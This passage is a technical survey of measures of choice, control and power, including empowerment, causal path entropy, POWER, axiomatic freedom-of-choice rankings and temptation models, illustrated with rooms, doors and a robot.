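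*Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) defines causal entropy as the average uncertainty about one variable after someone sets another, and it also requires the analyst to choose the weights, in this case the probability of each setting. If the occupant's choice of door is the variable being set, room A has a causal entropy of zero because each door determines the destination. Adding the coin-toss door with equal weight raises the causal entropy to 1/3 of a bit, which makes the occupant seem to have less control.

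### The entropy of future paths

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, propose that intelligent behaviour might arise from a tendency to keep many futures open. They score a system's present state by the entropy of the paths it could follow over a fixed period. In bits, for a system with finitely many paths, this is

causal path entropy = − sum over paths of P(path) log₂ P(path).

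They then simulate a force that pushes a system towards states with higher scores. The force moves a particle to the middle of its box, and it makes a cart swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) still describes this entropy as a measure of how diverse an agent's future options are.

The probabilities in the formula come from the system's dynamics and from random disturbances from its surroundings. In the simulations, a heat bath supplies the disturbances. The entropy therefore measures how unpredictable the path is and can fall when a new path becomes available.

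Consider a walker who steps left or right at random ten times. There are 1,024 equally likely paths, so the path entropy is 10 bits. Now add a third move, into a pit with no way out, and let the walker make each of the three moves with probability 1/3. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, a reply to Wissner-Gross and Freer, writes the entropy of such a path as a sum over steps, where each term is the expected entropy of the next step. A free walker's next step has an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, while a walker in the pit has none. The chance of still being free falls by a third with each step, so the total is

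log₂ 3 × [ 1 + 2/3 + (2/3)² + … + (2/3)⁹ ] ≈ 4.7 bits.

The pit's effect on path entropy depends on how far ahead we look. Over three steps, the pit raises it from 3 bits to 3.35, because the pit adds variety and the walker will often avoid it for that long. Over four steps, the pit lowers path entropy from 4 bits to 3.82. With the pit, path entropy never exceeds 4.75 bits, however long the walk.

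A walker who chooses each step keeps all 1,024 old paths and gains another 1,023 that end in the pit, since the walker can enter it after any sequence of zero to nine ordinary steps. Each path results from a different choice of moves, so the capacity from action sequences to paths is log₂ 2,047, or about 11 bits.

*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) uses a version of the principle that gives all available future paths the same probability. Path entropy is then the logarithm of the number of paths, and it rises from 10 bits to 11 when we add the pit. But a walker who follows those probabilities chooses some moves more often than others. It enters the pit on the first step only once in 2,047 attempts, because only one path starts that way.

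The original measure correctly falls for someone who actually moves at random. For them the pit is a hazard, like the trapdoor in room B, so the inclusion axiom doesn't apply to it.

### Entropy as a proxy for choice

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, train one agent to help another, the leader, without knowing the leader's goal. The helper tries to give the leader more choice, for example by holding a door open. They considered using the leader's empowerment, but calculating it requires a simulator and knowledge of the leader's possible actions. They wanted something that the helper could estimate just by watching, so they define three measures based on the leader's own policy:

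- Discrete choice is the number of states in which the leader could be after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, which equals one-step entropic choice if each action leads to a different state.

The leader is assumed to be Boltzmann-rational, so it takes better actions more often but gives every action some probability. When it gains an action, the old action sequences become less likely, but their probabilities stay above zero, so the states they lead to still count. Discrete choice therefore satisfies the weak axiom in this case.

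The two entropies can fall when an option is added. In room C, the only exit is a revolving door that leads to the garden or the street with equal probability. Suppose a builder adds a door that always leads to the garden, and the leader uses both doors equally often. The leader now reaches the garden with probability 3/4, and entropic choice falls from 1 bit to 0.81 because the destination is more predictable. But the leader, who previously had no control over the destination, now has some, so empowerment rises from zero to 0.32 bits, and POWER with independent uniform rewards rises from 0.50 to 0.58.

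An option can also lower these scores by being very good. Suppose the leader is in room A, values both exits at 0, and chooses each exit with probability proportional to e raised to its value. Immediate choice is then 1 bit. If the leader gains a library door worth 3, it takes that door 91% of the time and each of the others about 4.5% of the time, so immediate choice falls to 0.53 bits. A helper rewarded for the leader's immediate choice would lose reward at that step by opening the library.

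Franzmeyer and colleagues note that entropic choice equals empowerment if the world is deterministic and the action probabilities in empowerment are those of the leader's policy. But empowerment satisfies the axiom because it maximises over those probabilities, and fixing them removes the maximisation. The measures still often worked well in their tests. For a leader moving at random on a grid, all three measures gave higher scores to positions away from the walls and the lowest score to a dead end. Helpers trained on the measures matched and sometimes beat helpers trained on the leader's actual rewards, though in some experiments maximising choice led to poor behaviour.

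One could restore the weak axiom by taking the highest entropy that any policy can produce, since adding an action removes no policies. But entropy would still not distinguish chance from choice. Room C would score 1 bit, the same as room A, even though the occupant of room C cannot control where the revolving door leads.

### When chance picks from the set

The simplest average over options is the average value of the items on a menu. Suppose a menu has one item, worth 10. Adding an item worth 2 lowers the average to 6, although a diner who can choose still gets 10.

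This average makes sense if an option is selected at random. In *Ranking Completely Uncertain Decisions by the Uniform Expected Utility Criterion*, Gravel, Marchant and Sen study decisions whose possible consequences are known but whose probabilities are not. They identify the axioms under which a person treats all the consequences as equally likely and ranks decisions by their expected utility. Under this criterion, a decision that could be worth 10 or 2 gets a score of 6, the average of the two.

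In a later paper, *Conditional Expected Utility Criteria for Decision Making under Ignorance or Objective Ambiguity* (2016), the same economists allow some consequences to be more plausible than others. Write p(x) for the plausibility of consequence x and u(x) for its utility. The score of a set A is then

sum over x in A of p(x)u(x), divided by the sum over x in A of p(x).

If the item worth 10 is nine times as plausible as the item worth 2, adding the second item lowers the score only to 9.2. Giving the second item a smaller weight makes the drop smaller but can't eliminate it, because every p(x) must be positive.

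Gravel and colleagues defend averages against rules based only on the best and worst consequences. Suppose one decision pays either $1 or $1,000,000, and another pays any whole number of dollars from 0 to 999,999. The first has a better best case and a better worst case, but they argue that the second offers a better chance of a large gain. Their argument depends on some aversion to risk, because with equal probabilities the first decision pays one dollar more on average. If utility is the square root of the payment, the average utility is about 500 for the first decision and 667 for the second.

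All these averages satisfy the Gärdenfors principle, under which adding a new best item improves a set and adding a new worst item worsens it. They also give the union of two disjoint sets a score between the scores of the two sets. If one set scores higher than the other, adding the other's items to it therefore lowers its score, which violates the inclusion axiom. Such an average can satisfy the axiom only if every item has the same utility.

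### The Kannai–Peleg theorem

The Gärdenfors principle also conflicts with another reasonable condition, independence, which says that if set A is strictly better than set B, adding the same new item to both must not make B strictly better. Averaging can violate independence. A set with one item worth 6 ranks above a set with items worth 10 and 1, which averages 5.5. After we add an item worth 0 to both sets, the averages are 3 and 3.67, so the order reverses.

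The problem also affects rankings that don't use averages. In 1984, Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved that when six or more items are strictly ordered from best to worst, no complete and transitive ranking of the nonempty finite sets of these items satisfies both the Gärdenfors principle and independence.

The proof first shows that every set ties with the set containing only its best and worst items. Suppose a set has at least three items. By repeated use of the Gärdenfors principle, the set without its best item is still better than the worst item alone. Adding the best item to both sides of this comparison and applying independence shows that the full set is at least as good as the pair. The same argument with best and worst exchanged shows that the pair is at least as good as the full set, so they tie.

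Now label six items x₁ to x₆, from best to worst, and compare {x₂, x₅} with {x₃}.

1. Suppose {x₃} is strictly better. Adding x₆ to both makes {x₃, x₆} at least as good as {x₂, x₅, x₆}. Filling in the items between best and worst doesn't change a set's rank, so {x₃, x₄, x₅, x₆} is at least as good as {x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅, x₆}. But the larger set only adds x₂, which is better than everything in the smaller one, so the Gärdenfors principle requires the larger set to be strictly better.
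2. So {x₂, x₅} must be at least as good as {x₃}, and therefore strictly better than {x₄}. Adding x₁ to both and filling in the gaps makes {x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅} at least as good as {x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄}. But the larger set only adds x₅, which is worse than everything in the smaller one, so the larger set must be strictly worse.

Both possibilities lead to a contradiction. Barberà and colleagues note that six is the smallest number of items for which this happens, since suitable rankings exist for five or fewer. Kannai and Peleg credit Peter Fishburn with explaining what each condition excludes. Conditions like the Gärdenfors principle tend to rule out ranking sets by total value, since adding a poor item with positive value would raise the total. Independence is meant to rule out ranking sets by average value.

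A stronger version of independence, under which a strict preference must stay strict, leads to a contradiction with only three items, even if the ranking is incomplete or intransitive. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* searched for more such conflicts by computer, covering about a million combinations of 20 conditions for up to eight items, and found 84 impossibility theorems. One of them involves a set of conditions that economists had published as consistent.

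None of this counts against the inclusion axiom. If the agent picks the item, we can rank each set by its best item. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies independence and the weak inclusion axiom for any number of items. It violates the Gärdenfors principle, but that principle is meant for sets from which an item is picked by chance.

The same difference explains why uniform expected utility doesn't suit a measure of control. Gravel and colleagues illustrate their theory with an official who is considering limits on carbon emissions and has several scientific estimates of future warming. If another credible study predicts worse damage under a policy, the official has reason to think less of that policy, because nobody can choose which estimate is right. But the occupant of a room can choose which door to use, so adding a door to somewhere unpleasant doesn't make them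 more likely to end up there unless they make mistakes that depend on what else is available.

### Averages that never change

Averaging over options doesn't always lower the score. Suppose the occupant of a room picks a door at random without knowing the rewards, and each place has an average reward of 1/2. The expected reward is 1/2 whether there are two doors or a hundred. If we replace the optimal policy in the POWER formula with a random one, every state in every MDP scores 1/2, because the policy doesn't depend on the rewards and so collects the average reward at each step. This holds whenever all places have the same average reward, as they do when rewards are independent and identically distributed. If the library's average reward were 0.2 instead, adding it to room A would lower the random occupant's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.4.

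Path entropy can be constant too. Kappen shows that if the random disturbances are equally strong everywhere, every starting state has the same path entropy, so the force that Wissner-Gross and Freer propose is zero. Wissner-Gross and Freer rely on the walls of a bounded region to make some states better than others. Kappen replies that objects in their examples bounce off the walls elastically, which doesn't change the entropy, although absorbing walls could change it. The pit was similar to an absorbing wall, because the walker's random steps stopped there.

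## Must every added option count for something?

An average over options can fall when an agent gains a poor one. A count of options rises with every addition, so it satisfies both the weak and strict forms of the inclusion axiom. But a count gives a second door to the garden as much weight as a first door to the library. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call the weak axiom uncontroversial and expect any sensible ranking by freedom to satisfy it, but economists disagree about the strict one.

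### Three conditions that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, derived counting from three conditions. Write A ≻ B if menu A is strictly better than menu B. For all nonempty menus from a finite set of items:

1. Single-item rule: {x} ~ {y}. A menu with one item offers no choice, whatever the item is.
2. Second-item rule: {x, y} ≻ {x} if x and y are different.
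3. Independence: if item z is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {z} ≽ B ∪ {z}.

If the ranking is also transitive, then A ≽ B exactly when A has at least as many items as B.

The proof first shows that menus of equal size tie. The single-item rule covers size one. Suppose all menus with n items tie, and take two menus with n + 1 items. If they share an item, remove it from both. The remaining menus have n items each, so they tie, and by independence the original menus tie too. If the two menus share no items, replace one item of the second with an item from the first. The resulting menu shares an item with each of the originals, so it ties with both, and by transitivity they tie with each other.

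The rest of the proof shows that adding an item g to a menu F always improves it. For any item f in F, the second-item rule gives {f, g} ≻ {f}, and adding the rest of F to both sides gives F ∪ {g} ≻ F. If A is larger than B, some part of A has as many items as B and ties with it. Adding each remaining item of A improves that part, so A ≻ B.

The proof that menus of equal size tie doesn't use the second-item rule. If we replace that rule with the weak inclusion axiom, only one other ranking becomes possible, in which all menus tie. Anyone who wants to avoid ranking menus by size without treating them all as equal must therefore reject the single-item rule or independence.

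One-step empowerment and POWER with independent uniform rewards both satisfy the first two conditions but violate independence. If the items are futures, a single one always has a POWER of 1/2 and an empowerment of zero, and adding a second, different future raises both scores. A door to the street and a door that leads to the garden or the street on a coin toss score the same alone. If we add a garden door to each, the menu with the street door has a POWER of 0.67 and an empowerment of 1 bit, while the menu with the coin-toss door has only 0.58 and 0.32 bits, because the coin toss partly duplicates the garden door.

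### A second car in another colour

One traveller can only take a train, and another can only take a red car. The single-item rule ranks their menus, {train} and {red car}, equally. If a blue car is added to both menus, independence implies that {train, blue car} and {red car, blue car} also tie. But the second traveller still has to drive. Pattanaik and Xu acknowledged this weakness and called counting a "naive principle".

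One response is to measure how varied the options are. *Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan 2012) surveys two such proposals. In 1993 Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert treated options as points in space, with coordinates that could describe features such as speed and price. The range of a menu is its convex hull, the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Under one of the conditions, an added option improves the menu if it lies outside this region and changes nothing if it lies inside. Next-step containment treats mixtures the same way, because an agent can produce them by tossing coins. The rule is less convincing for cars, because someone who can buy a slow, cheap car or a fast, expensive one can't combine them into the car of medium speed and price that they may want.

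Ryan also reports a theorem by Danilov, Koshevoy and Savaglio about rankings that may leave some pairs of menus unranked. Suppose such a ranking is transitive, satisfies the weak axiom, and preserves every comparison A ≽ B when the same items are added to both menus. Then there is a rule for filling in menus such that A ≽ B exactly when the filled-in A contains the filled-in B. Containment with mixtures is one such ranking, where filling in a menu means adding all its mixtures. This one-way version of independence is therefore compatible with ignoring redundant options, as long as the ranking can be incomplete.

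The other proposal sorts a menu's items into groups whose members are all similar to each other, and scores the menu by the smallest number of groups needed. Two cars and a train need two groups. Removing an item never increases the number of groups needed, so the score satisfies the weak axiom. But it can violate Kreps's second axiom, because an item that adds nothing to one menu can add something to a larger menu containing it. Suppose a buyer finds red similar to orange and orange similar to yellow, but not red to yellow. Adding a red car to a menu with only an orange one leaves the score at 1, but adding it to a menu with an orange and a yellow one raises the score from 1 to 2. No expected best choice can therefore reproduce this score.

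### Three dreadful options

Amartya Sen objected in 1991 that a choice among three dreadful options doesn't offer as much freedom as a choice among three good ones. He also challenged the single-item rule with the example of someone who wants to walk home from the office. Under the rule, being allowed only to hop home on one leg offers as much freedom as being allowed only to walk, which Sen considered absurd given what the person wants. The example also counts against the second-item rule, because adding permission to hop hardly improves on permission to walk.

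One reply is that the extent of someone's freedom differs from its value, a distinction Ryan uses to organise the literature. Counting might measure the extent correctly even if the options are worthless. This reply preserves the single-item rule, but then a higher count is no longer a reason to prefer a menu.

A ranking can also account for quality and keep the strict axiom. One method compares the best items first and uses the number of items only to break ties. Another gives each item a positive weight and adds the weights. If good items have weight 10 and dreadful ones have weight 1, Sen's two menus score 30 and 3. Both methods drop the single-item rule, but an added item still improves any menu. Adding permission to hop to permission to walk must therefore be an improvement, if only a slight one, so these methods answer only half of the objection.

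### Options that someone might reasonably choose

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had already proposed a different test in 1982. They considered all the preferences that a reasonable person in the chooser's position might have. An option is significant on a menu if at least one of these preferences ranks it strictly above every other option there. Adding a significant option should increase freedom, and adding an insignificant one should leave it unchanged.

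Jones and Sugden showed that these principles conflict with the single-item rule. Suppose every reasonable person would rather walk than hop. Then:

- {hop, walk} ≻ {hop}, because walking is significant.
- {hop} ~ {walk}, by the single-item rule.
- {walk} ~ {hop, walk}, because hopping is insignificant.

By transitivity, {hop, walk} would have to be strictly better than itself.

Sugden later questioned the principle about significant options. If freedom matters because choosing exercises our judgement, a larger menu may offer less of what makes freedom valuable, because adding an obviously superior option to three closely matched ones can remove the need for judgement. This would violate even the weak axiom. The objection is serious against the axiom as a condition on that kind of freedom, but much weaker against it as a condition on power, because an obviously superior option makes it easier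 to achieve one's goals. For power, the single-item rule is the better one to give up when everyone agrees which option is worse.

A simple score based on this approach is the number of items that at least one reasonable preference ranks best. But it violates the weak axiom. Suppose a menu has three unreliable cars, each ranked best by some reasonable preference, so it scores 3. If we add a reliable car that every reasonable preference ranks best, the score falls to 1.

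Puppe and Xu avoid this by looking at both menus together. They call an option essential if removing it from a menu reduces the freedom that the menu offers, a notion that Puppe introduced in 1996. To compare A with B, they find the essential options in A ∪ B and count how many belong to each menu. If every option is always essential, this amounts to counting. If only one option on each menu is essential, it amounts to comparing the best items. The rule satisfies the weak axiom, but it can go round in a circle, as in this example adapted from theirs:

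| Comparison | Essential options on each side |
|---|---|
| Three unreliable cars against train and bus | 3 to 2 |
| Train and bus against the reliable car | 2 to 1 |
| The reliable car against three unreliable cars | 1 to 0 |

Each menu on the left beats the one on the right, and no numerical score can reproduce such a cycle.

Puppe and Xu also require that an option that is essential on a menu remain essential on any smaller menu that includes it. For complete and transitive rankings that satisfy the weak axiom, this requirement is equivalent to Kreps's second axiom. Klaus Nehring and Puppe used Kreps's theorem to show that for any such ranking there is a set of preferences such that an added option improves a menu exactly when at least one of them ranks it strictly above everything already there. One can thus infer the preferences that make options significant from the ranking, much as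 Kreps inferred possible future tastes.

Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995 that the theory of flexibility could also serve as a theory of freedom, and he still gave this idea mild support in *Freedom and Social Choice* (2006). A menu's score is then the expected value of its best option when tastes are uncertain. Suppose each possible buyer values their favourite unreliable car at 6 and the reliable car at 9. Adding the reliable car raises the score from 6 to 9, although it reduces the number of cars that are some possible buyer's favourite from 3 to 1.

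Even if we don't know how likely each preference is, we can rank A at least as high as B when A's best item is at least as good as B's under every preference considered. This partial ranking has the same form as Oberman's dominance order, with preferences in place of reward functions. In *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing*, Foster treats Arrow's proposal as an extension of a partial ranking.

### The complete ranking closest to containment

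Counting is also the complete ranking closest to containment when, as in Nishimura and Ok, distance is the number of disagreements, across all shortlists, about which menus are unbeaten. With two items, x and y, there are four menus, including the empty one. Containment doesn't rank {x} against {y}, and counting ties them, so both menus are unbeaten on a shortlist of the two under either ranking. The rankings also agree on every other shortlist, so the distance between them is zero. A ranking that puts {x} above {y} disagrees with containment about {y} on two shortlists, one with just these two menus and one that also has the empty menu, so its distance from containment is 2.

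Kemeny, Snell and Bogart's older measure of distance gives a different result. It is the number of statements of the form "A is at least as good as B" that hold in one ranking but not the other. Tying {x} with {y} adds two statements to containment, while ranking one above the other adds only one. The counting rule, which ties them, is therefore further from containment than either ranking that breaks the tie arbitrarily.

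The result depends on treating two unranked menus much like two tied ones. That makes sense if we care only about which menus someone might choose. But the result doesn't support the strict axiom, because containment already ranks a larger menu strictly above any menu it contains, and Nishimura and Ok prove that a closest complete ranking must preserve such comparisons.

### When a new future raises POWER

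Let x be a new future. For each reward function, adding x raises the best available reward by the amount by which x's reward exceeds the old best, or by zero if it doesn't. The rise in POWER is the average of these amounts over the distribution of reward functions, so it is positive exactly when x has a positive probability of being strictly better than every existing future.

Turner and colleagues call a future non-dominated if it is uniquely best for some reward function at some discount factor. But adding a non-dominated future strictly raises POWER only if the distribution can produce reward functions for which that future is uniquely best at the discount factor in use.

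With independent uniform rewards, every added future that isn't a mixture of the existing ones raises POWER. By the hyperplane argument, some reward function makes such a future strictly best. Adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change which future is best, so we can rescale them to lie between 0 and 1. The new future also stays best under small enough changes to the rewards, so the reward functions that favour it have positive probability. POWER therefore satisfies the strict axiom if mixtures count as already available. With a narrower distribution, it may satisfy only the weak form. For example, if the agent can have only one goal, an added future raises POWER only if it is better for that goal than every existing future.

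Puppe proposed a compromise between the two forms, under which every menu must have at least one essential option. POWER with independent uniform rewards satisfies this condition, but empowerment can violate it. Suppose a room has four doors, each of which leads to one of two places with equal probability:

- garden or street
- library or workshop
- garden or library
- street or workshop

Someone who sees where the occupant ends up can tell the first door from the second without error, so those two doors alone provide 1 bit of empowerment. The last two doors also provide 1 bit, and all four together provide no more. Removing any one door leaves one of these pairs intact, so empowerment stays at 1 bit and no door is essential. But removing both the first and third doors lowers empowerment to 0.5 bits. POWER, by contrast, falls from 0.667 to 0.642 when any single door is removed.

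### Useless and catastrophic options

Suppose the occupant of room A is a robot, and a builder adds one door. The next table compares five possible doors, including one to a cellar that is useless to everyone and one to a furnace that destroys the robot. In the first POWER column, all rewards are drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In the second, only the rewards for the garden, the street and the library are drawn this way, and the reward is fixed at 0 in the cellar and −10 in the furnace.

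| Added door | Number of doors | Empowerment (bits) | POWER, all rewards uniform | POWER, cellar and furnace fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Second garden door | 3 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Garden or street, coin toss | 3 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Cellar | 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| Furnace | 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| Library | 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The duplicate and the coin toss add doors but no new futures, so they raise only the number of doors. The cellar and the furnace do add futures. In the model, the furnace and the garden are both states that the robot can enter but never leave. Empowerment does not account for which one the robot would rather enter. When rewards are drawn uniformly, each of the three places, including the furnace, has a one in three chance of being the robot's favourite.

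Counting every added option can produce strange rankings. If room A gained a furnace, a crusher and an acid bath, the robot would have five distinct exits. Empowerment would be 2.32 bits and POWER with uniform rewards would be 0.83, both higher than in room B, which has a library and nothing dangerous. The inclusion axiom doesn't require this ranking, because neither room contains all the other's futures. The ranking comes from ignoring what the robot might want. An added option has much less effect when the robot already has many. If it can already reach any of 1,000 states with certainty, a furnace adds only about 0.0014 bits of empowerment.

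Giving credit for the furnace door also doesn't mean that a power-seeking robot would use it. Inside the furnace, the robot has only one future, so its empowerment is zero and its POWER with uniform rewards is 1/2, the lowest possible for that distribution.

With the fixed rewards, the furnace adds nothing to POWER. It would still add nothing if its reward were −1,000,000, because the robot never goes in. This satisfies the weak axiom and violates the strict one, even though the furnace is a new future rather than a mixture of old ones.

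Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the score. If we want to know what the robot can do, the furnace should count. An armed guard can do things that an unarmed guard can't, even if neither would want to shoot. A measure meant to reveal dangerous abilities shouldn't leave one out just because its owner is unlikely to want to use it.

If we want to measure how well placed the robot is to achieve its likely goals, the furnace should count only as much as those goals require. Suppose the robot carries secret documents, and in 1% of cases a thief is about to take them. The furnace is worth 1 in those cases and still −10 in all others. The better of the garden and the street is worth 2/3 on average, so the furnace door adds 1/3 in 1% of cases, which raises POWER by about 0.003. The library door raises it by 0.083, about 25 times as much.

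## Can an option make its owner worse off by tempting them?

A furnace door doesn't make the robot in room A worse off, because the robot can stay out. People can't always ignore an option so easily, and some pay to have one taken away. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, pointed to savers who join Christmas clubs or buy insurance policies despite poor returns, because these commit them to saving. He took his own salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* mentions an earlier example from the economist Alfred Marshall, who noticed that poor people preferred to buy coal or alcohol in small amounts, although keeping a stock at home would have been cheaper.

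Someone who pays to lose an option prefers a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it. The weak inclusion axiom is therefore false as a claim about that person's preferences, though it could still be true as a claim about what they are able to do.

Strotz explained such behaviour by the way people discount the future. Suppose a saver gives a weight of 1 to today, 0.5 to tomorrow and 0.4 to the day after, and can have either a treat worth 6 tomorrow or one worth 9 the day after. Today the first is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3 and the second 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, so the saver plans to wait. Tomorrow the saver will give a weight of 1 to that day and 0.5 to the next. The first treat will then be worth 6 and the second only 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, so the saver will take the first. Removing the early treat would therefore be worth 0.6 to the saver today.

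Strotz showed that people can be sure of sticking to their plans only if they discount at a constant rate, so that each extra day of delay multiplies the weight on a reward by the same factor. The discount factor γ in an MDP works this way. An agent that maximises discounted reward will still approve tomorrow of the plan it makes today, so it never needs to bind itself. POWER averages the optimal values of such agents, so it excludes the possibility that an agent will later want to abandon its plan.

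### The cost of resisting

*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) proposes that an option can harm a person even if they resist it. Suppose someone choosing a restaurant in the morning wants salad for lunch but knows that a burger will tempt them by lunchtime. They may prefer a restaurant that serves only salad to one that serves both. If they expect to give in, the menu with both dishes is no better than a menu with only the burger. If they expect to resist, it ranks between the two single-dish menus, because they will eat the salad but resisting the burger will take effort.

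Their central axiom, set betweenness, covers both cases:

If A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B.

The argument for it assumes that an unchosen option can never help, and that only the most tempting option on a menu does harm. Suppose the person would choose x from A ∪ B, where the most tempting option is y. Choosing x from whichever of A and B contains it is at least as good, so A ∪ B can't be better than both. Whichever menu contains y already has the most tempting option, so the person's choice from that menu is no harder to make from A ∪ B, and A ∪ B can't be worse than both.

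The weak inclusion axiom requires A ∪ B to rank at least as high as A. It and set betweenness can both hold only if A ∪ B ties with the better of the two menus, so the person ranks menus by their best items. Set betweenness also rules out a preference for flexibility. Kreps's diner violates set betweenness because he valued steak and fish together at 10 but separately at only 6 and 4.

Gul and Pesendorfer combine set betweenness with versions of the usual expected-utility axioms for menus of lotteries. They prove that a ranking satisfies all of these exactly when it follows a formula of this kind:

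U(A) = max over x in A of [ u(x) + v(x) ] − max over y in A of v(y).

Here u(x) is the value of x when it is the only item on the menu, and v(x) is how tempting it is. The person chooses the item with the highest u + v. Self-control reduces their utility by the difference in v between the most tempting item and the one they choose.

Let the salad have u = 5 and v = 0, and let the burger have u = 2. The scores depend on how tempting the burger is:

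| Menu | Burger has v = 2 | Burger has v = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 5 | 5 |
| Salad, burger | 3 | 2 |
| Burger | 2 | 2 |

With v = 2, the salad's total of 5 exceeds the burger's total of 4. The person eats the salad, but resisting the burger has a self-control cost of 2, so the menu scores 3. With v = 4, the burger's total is 6. The person gives in and has no self-control cost, but gets a lunch worth only 2. The choice changes at v = 3, where the self-control cost of resisting the burger would equal the difference in worth between the two lunches.

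In a limiting case of the theory, resisting is so hard that the person always takes the most tempting item, as Strotz's saver does. Noor and Takeoka (2009), in *Uphill Self-Control*, instead assume that each further unit of temptation is harder to resist than the last. Their model keeps set betweenness but drops independence, one of the expected-utility axioms.

### Tastes that count against a menu

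When Dekel and colleagues extended Kreps's theory to lotteries, they also dropped the inclusion axiom. One of their formulas is

V(A) = sum over subjective states s of w(s) × [ max over x in A of U(x, s) ],

where the weights w(s) can be negative. A positive weight belongs to a taste that the person wants to be able to satisfy, and a negative weight to one that they would rather be unable to satisfy. The formula for the lunch menus has two states, u + v with a weight of 1 and v with a weight of −1. In a later correction, Dekel and colleagues strengthened the continuity axiom, because the original was too weak to guarantee a weighted sum.

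If no weight is negative, the weak inclusion axiom holds, as it does for Kreps's formula. The converse is also true for lotteries, as long as the states represent different preferences and none is indifferent between all lotteries. For a finite number of states, a geometric proof treats lotteries as points in space. Expected utility gives each state a fixed direction of improvement, and different preferences have different directions. If a menu fills a small ball, the best lottery in each state is the point on the surface furthest in that state's direction. A new lottery just outside the ball, in the direction of a state with a negative weight, beats the existing lotteries in that state and no other, provided it is close enough to the surface. Adding it changes only the negative term, so V falls and the ranking violates the axiom.

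Lotteries fix the signs of the weights. Dekel and colleagues describe a ranking of menus without lotteries that has two representations. One taste must have a positive weight in the first and a negative weight in the second, so nobody could tell from the ranking whether the person wants to satisfy that taste.

The same algebra applies to any power score that subtracts one party's best outcome from another's. Suppose a trader and a rival can each use any open trade route, and we score the trader's power as the most the trader can earn minus the most the rival can earn. At first these amounts are 6 and 4, so the score is 2. A new route then opens that is worth 7 to the trader and 8 to the rival. The score falls to −1, although the trader can still use every old route and can now earn more than before. The score subtracts the rival's best outcome, just as the value of a lunch menu subtracts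 temptation. This score might measure the trader's advantage over the rival well, but it violates even the weak form of the axiom. Reporting the two amounts separately would avoid the problem, because each satisfies the weak form by itself.

Regret can produce a similar subtraction. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (Eyster, Li and Ridout, 2022) models people who adjust their tastes to justify past decisions. Bob pays $100 for a basketball ticket, and a snowstorm arrives on the day of the game. Going is worth 180 to him and driving through the snow costs 200, so he would be better off at home. But if he goes and persuades himself that he loves basketball, he can avoid admitting that buying the ticket was a mistake. Bob's total utility in the model includes a penalty for how far his decisions fall short of the best he could have made, judged by the tastes he has adopted.

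If Bob gives this penalty half the weight, he goes to the game, and his total utility is −60. If he had been given no choice about paying for the ticket, he would have had nothing to justify, so he would have stayed at home, with a total utility of −50. Once he has bought the ticket, he is therefore worse off for having been free to decline it.

### More than one temptation

Set betweenness allows at most one state with a negative weight. Dekel and colleagues object that someone might worry about two temptations, such as a sweet snack and a salty one. Adding both to a healthy snack could then be worse than adding either one alone.

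In *Multiple Temptations* (2010), John Stovall models a person who doesn't know which temptation they will face. A menu's value is Gul and Pesendorfer's formula averaged over the possible temptations. Suppose fruit is worth 5, and cake and crisps are worth 2 each. The person will crave either cake or crisps, with equal probability, and if the craved snack is on the menu, resisting it subtracts 2 from the value of the choice.

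| Menu | Craving for cake | Craving for crisps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fruit, cake | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Fruit, crisps | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| All three | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The menu with all three snacks combines the second and third menus but scores lower than either, so the ranking violates set betweenness. Gul and Pesendorfer had acknowledged that random or cumulative temptation could have this effect, but excluded such cases to stay close to the standard theory.

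Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that set betweenness excludes too much. They propose instead, among other axioms, that every menu contains an item the person would be willing to commit to. The snack menus satisfy this axiom, since committing to fruit is always worth 5. Kreps's diner doesn't, because neither steak nor fish alone is as good as having both available. The axiom separates people who fear temptation from people who are unsure what they will want.

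Uncertainty also makes it hard to tell whether someone resists temptation or gives in to it. Dekel and Lipman proved in 2012 that any ranking of menus that fits Gul and Pesendorfer's formula also fits a person who never exerts self-control but is tempted more strongly on some days than on others (cited in Toussaert 2018, *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*).

To see why, suppose the person picks the item with the highest v + tu, where t is their resolve that day and is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. As t increases, the maximum of v + tu rises at a rate equal to the u of the chosen item. The average u of the chosen items is therefore the total rise from t = 0 to t = 1. That rise is the maximum of u + v minus the maximum of v, which is Gul and Pesendorfer's formula.

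When the burger has v = 2, this person eats the salad only if t is above 2/3. The average value of lunch is then 1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × 2 = 3, the same as before. Someone with a score of 3 might always eat the salad after a struggle, or might eat the burger two days out of three without a struggle and so be unable to rely on getting the salad.

### Do people pay to avoid temptation?

Toussaert designed an experiment to tell these two people apart. She gave 120 participants at New York University the dull task of watching a number that changed every second and typing in its current value at five random moments, for $2 per correct answer. The temptation was to read a story during the task. Each participant had written about a strange event in their life, and an assistant had picked the most entertaining account. Anyone who read it gave up payment for one of the five answers.

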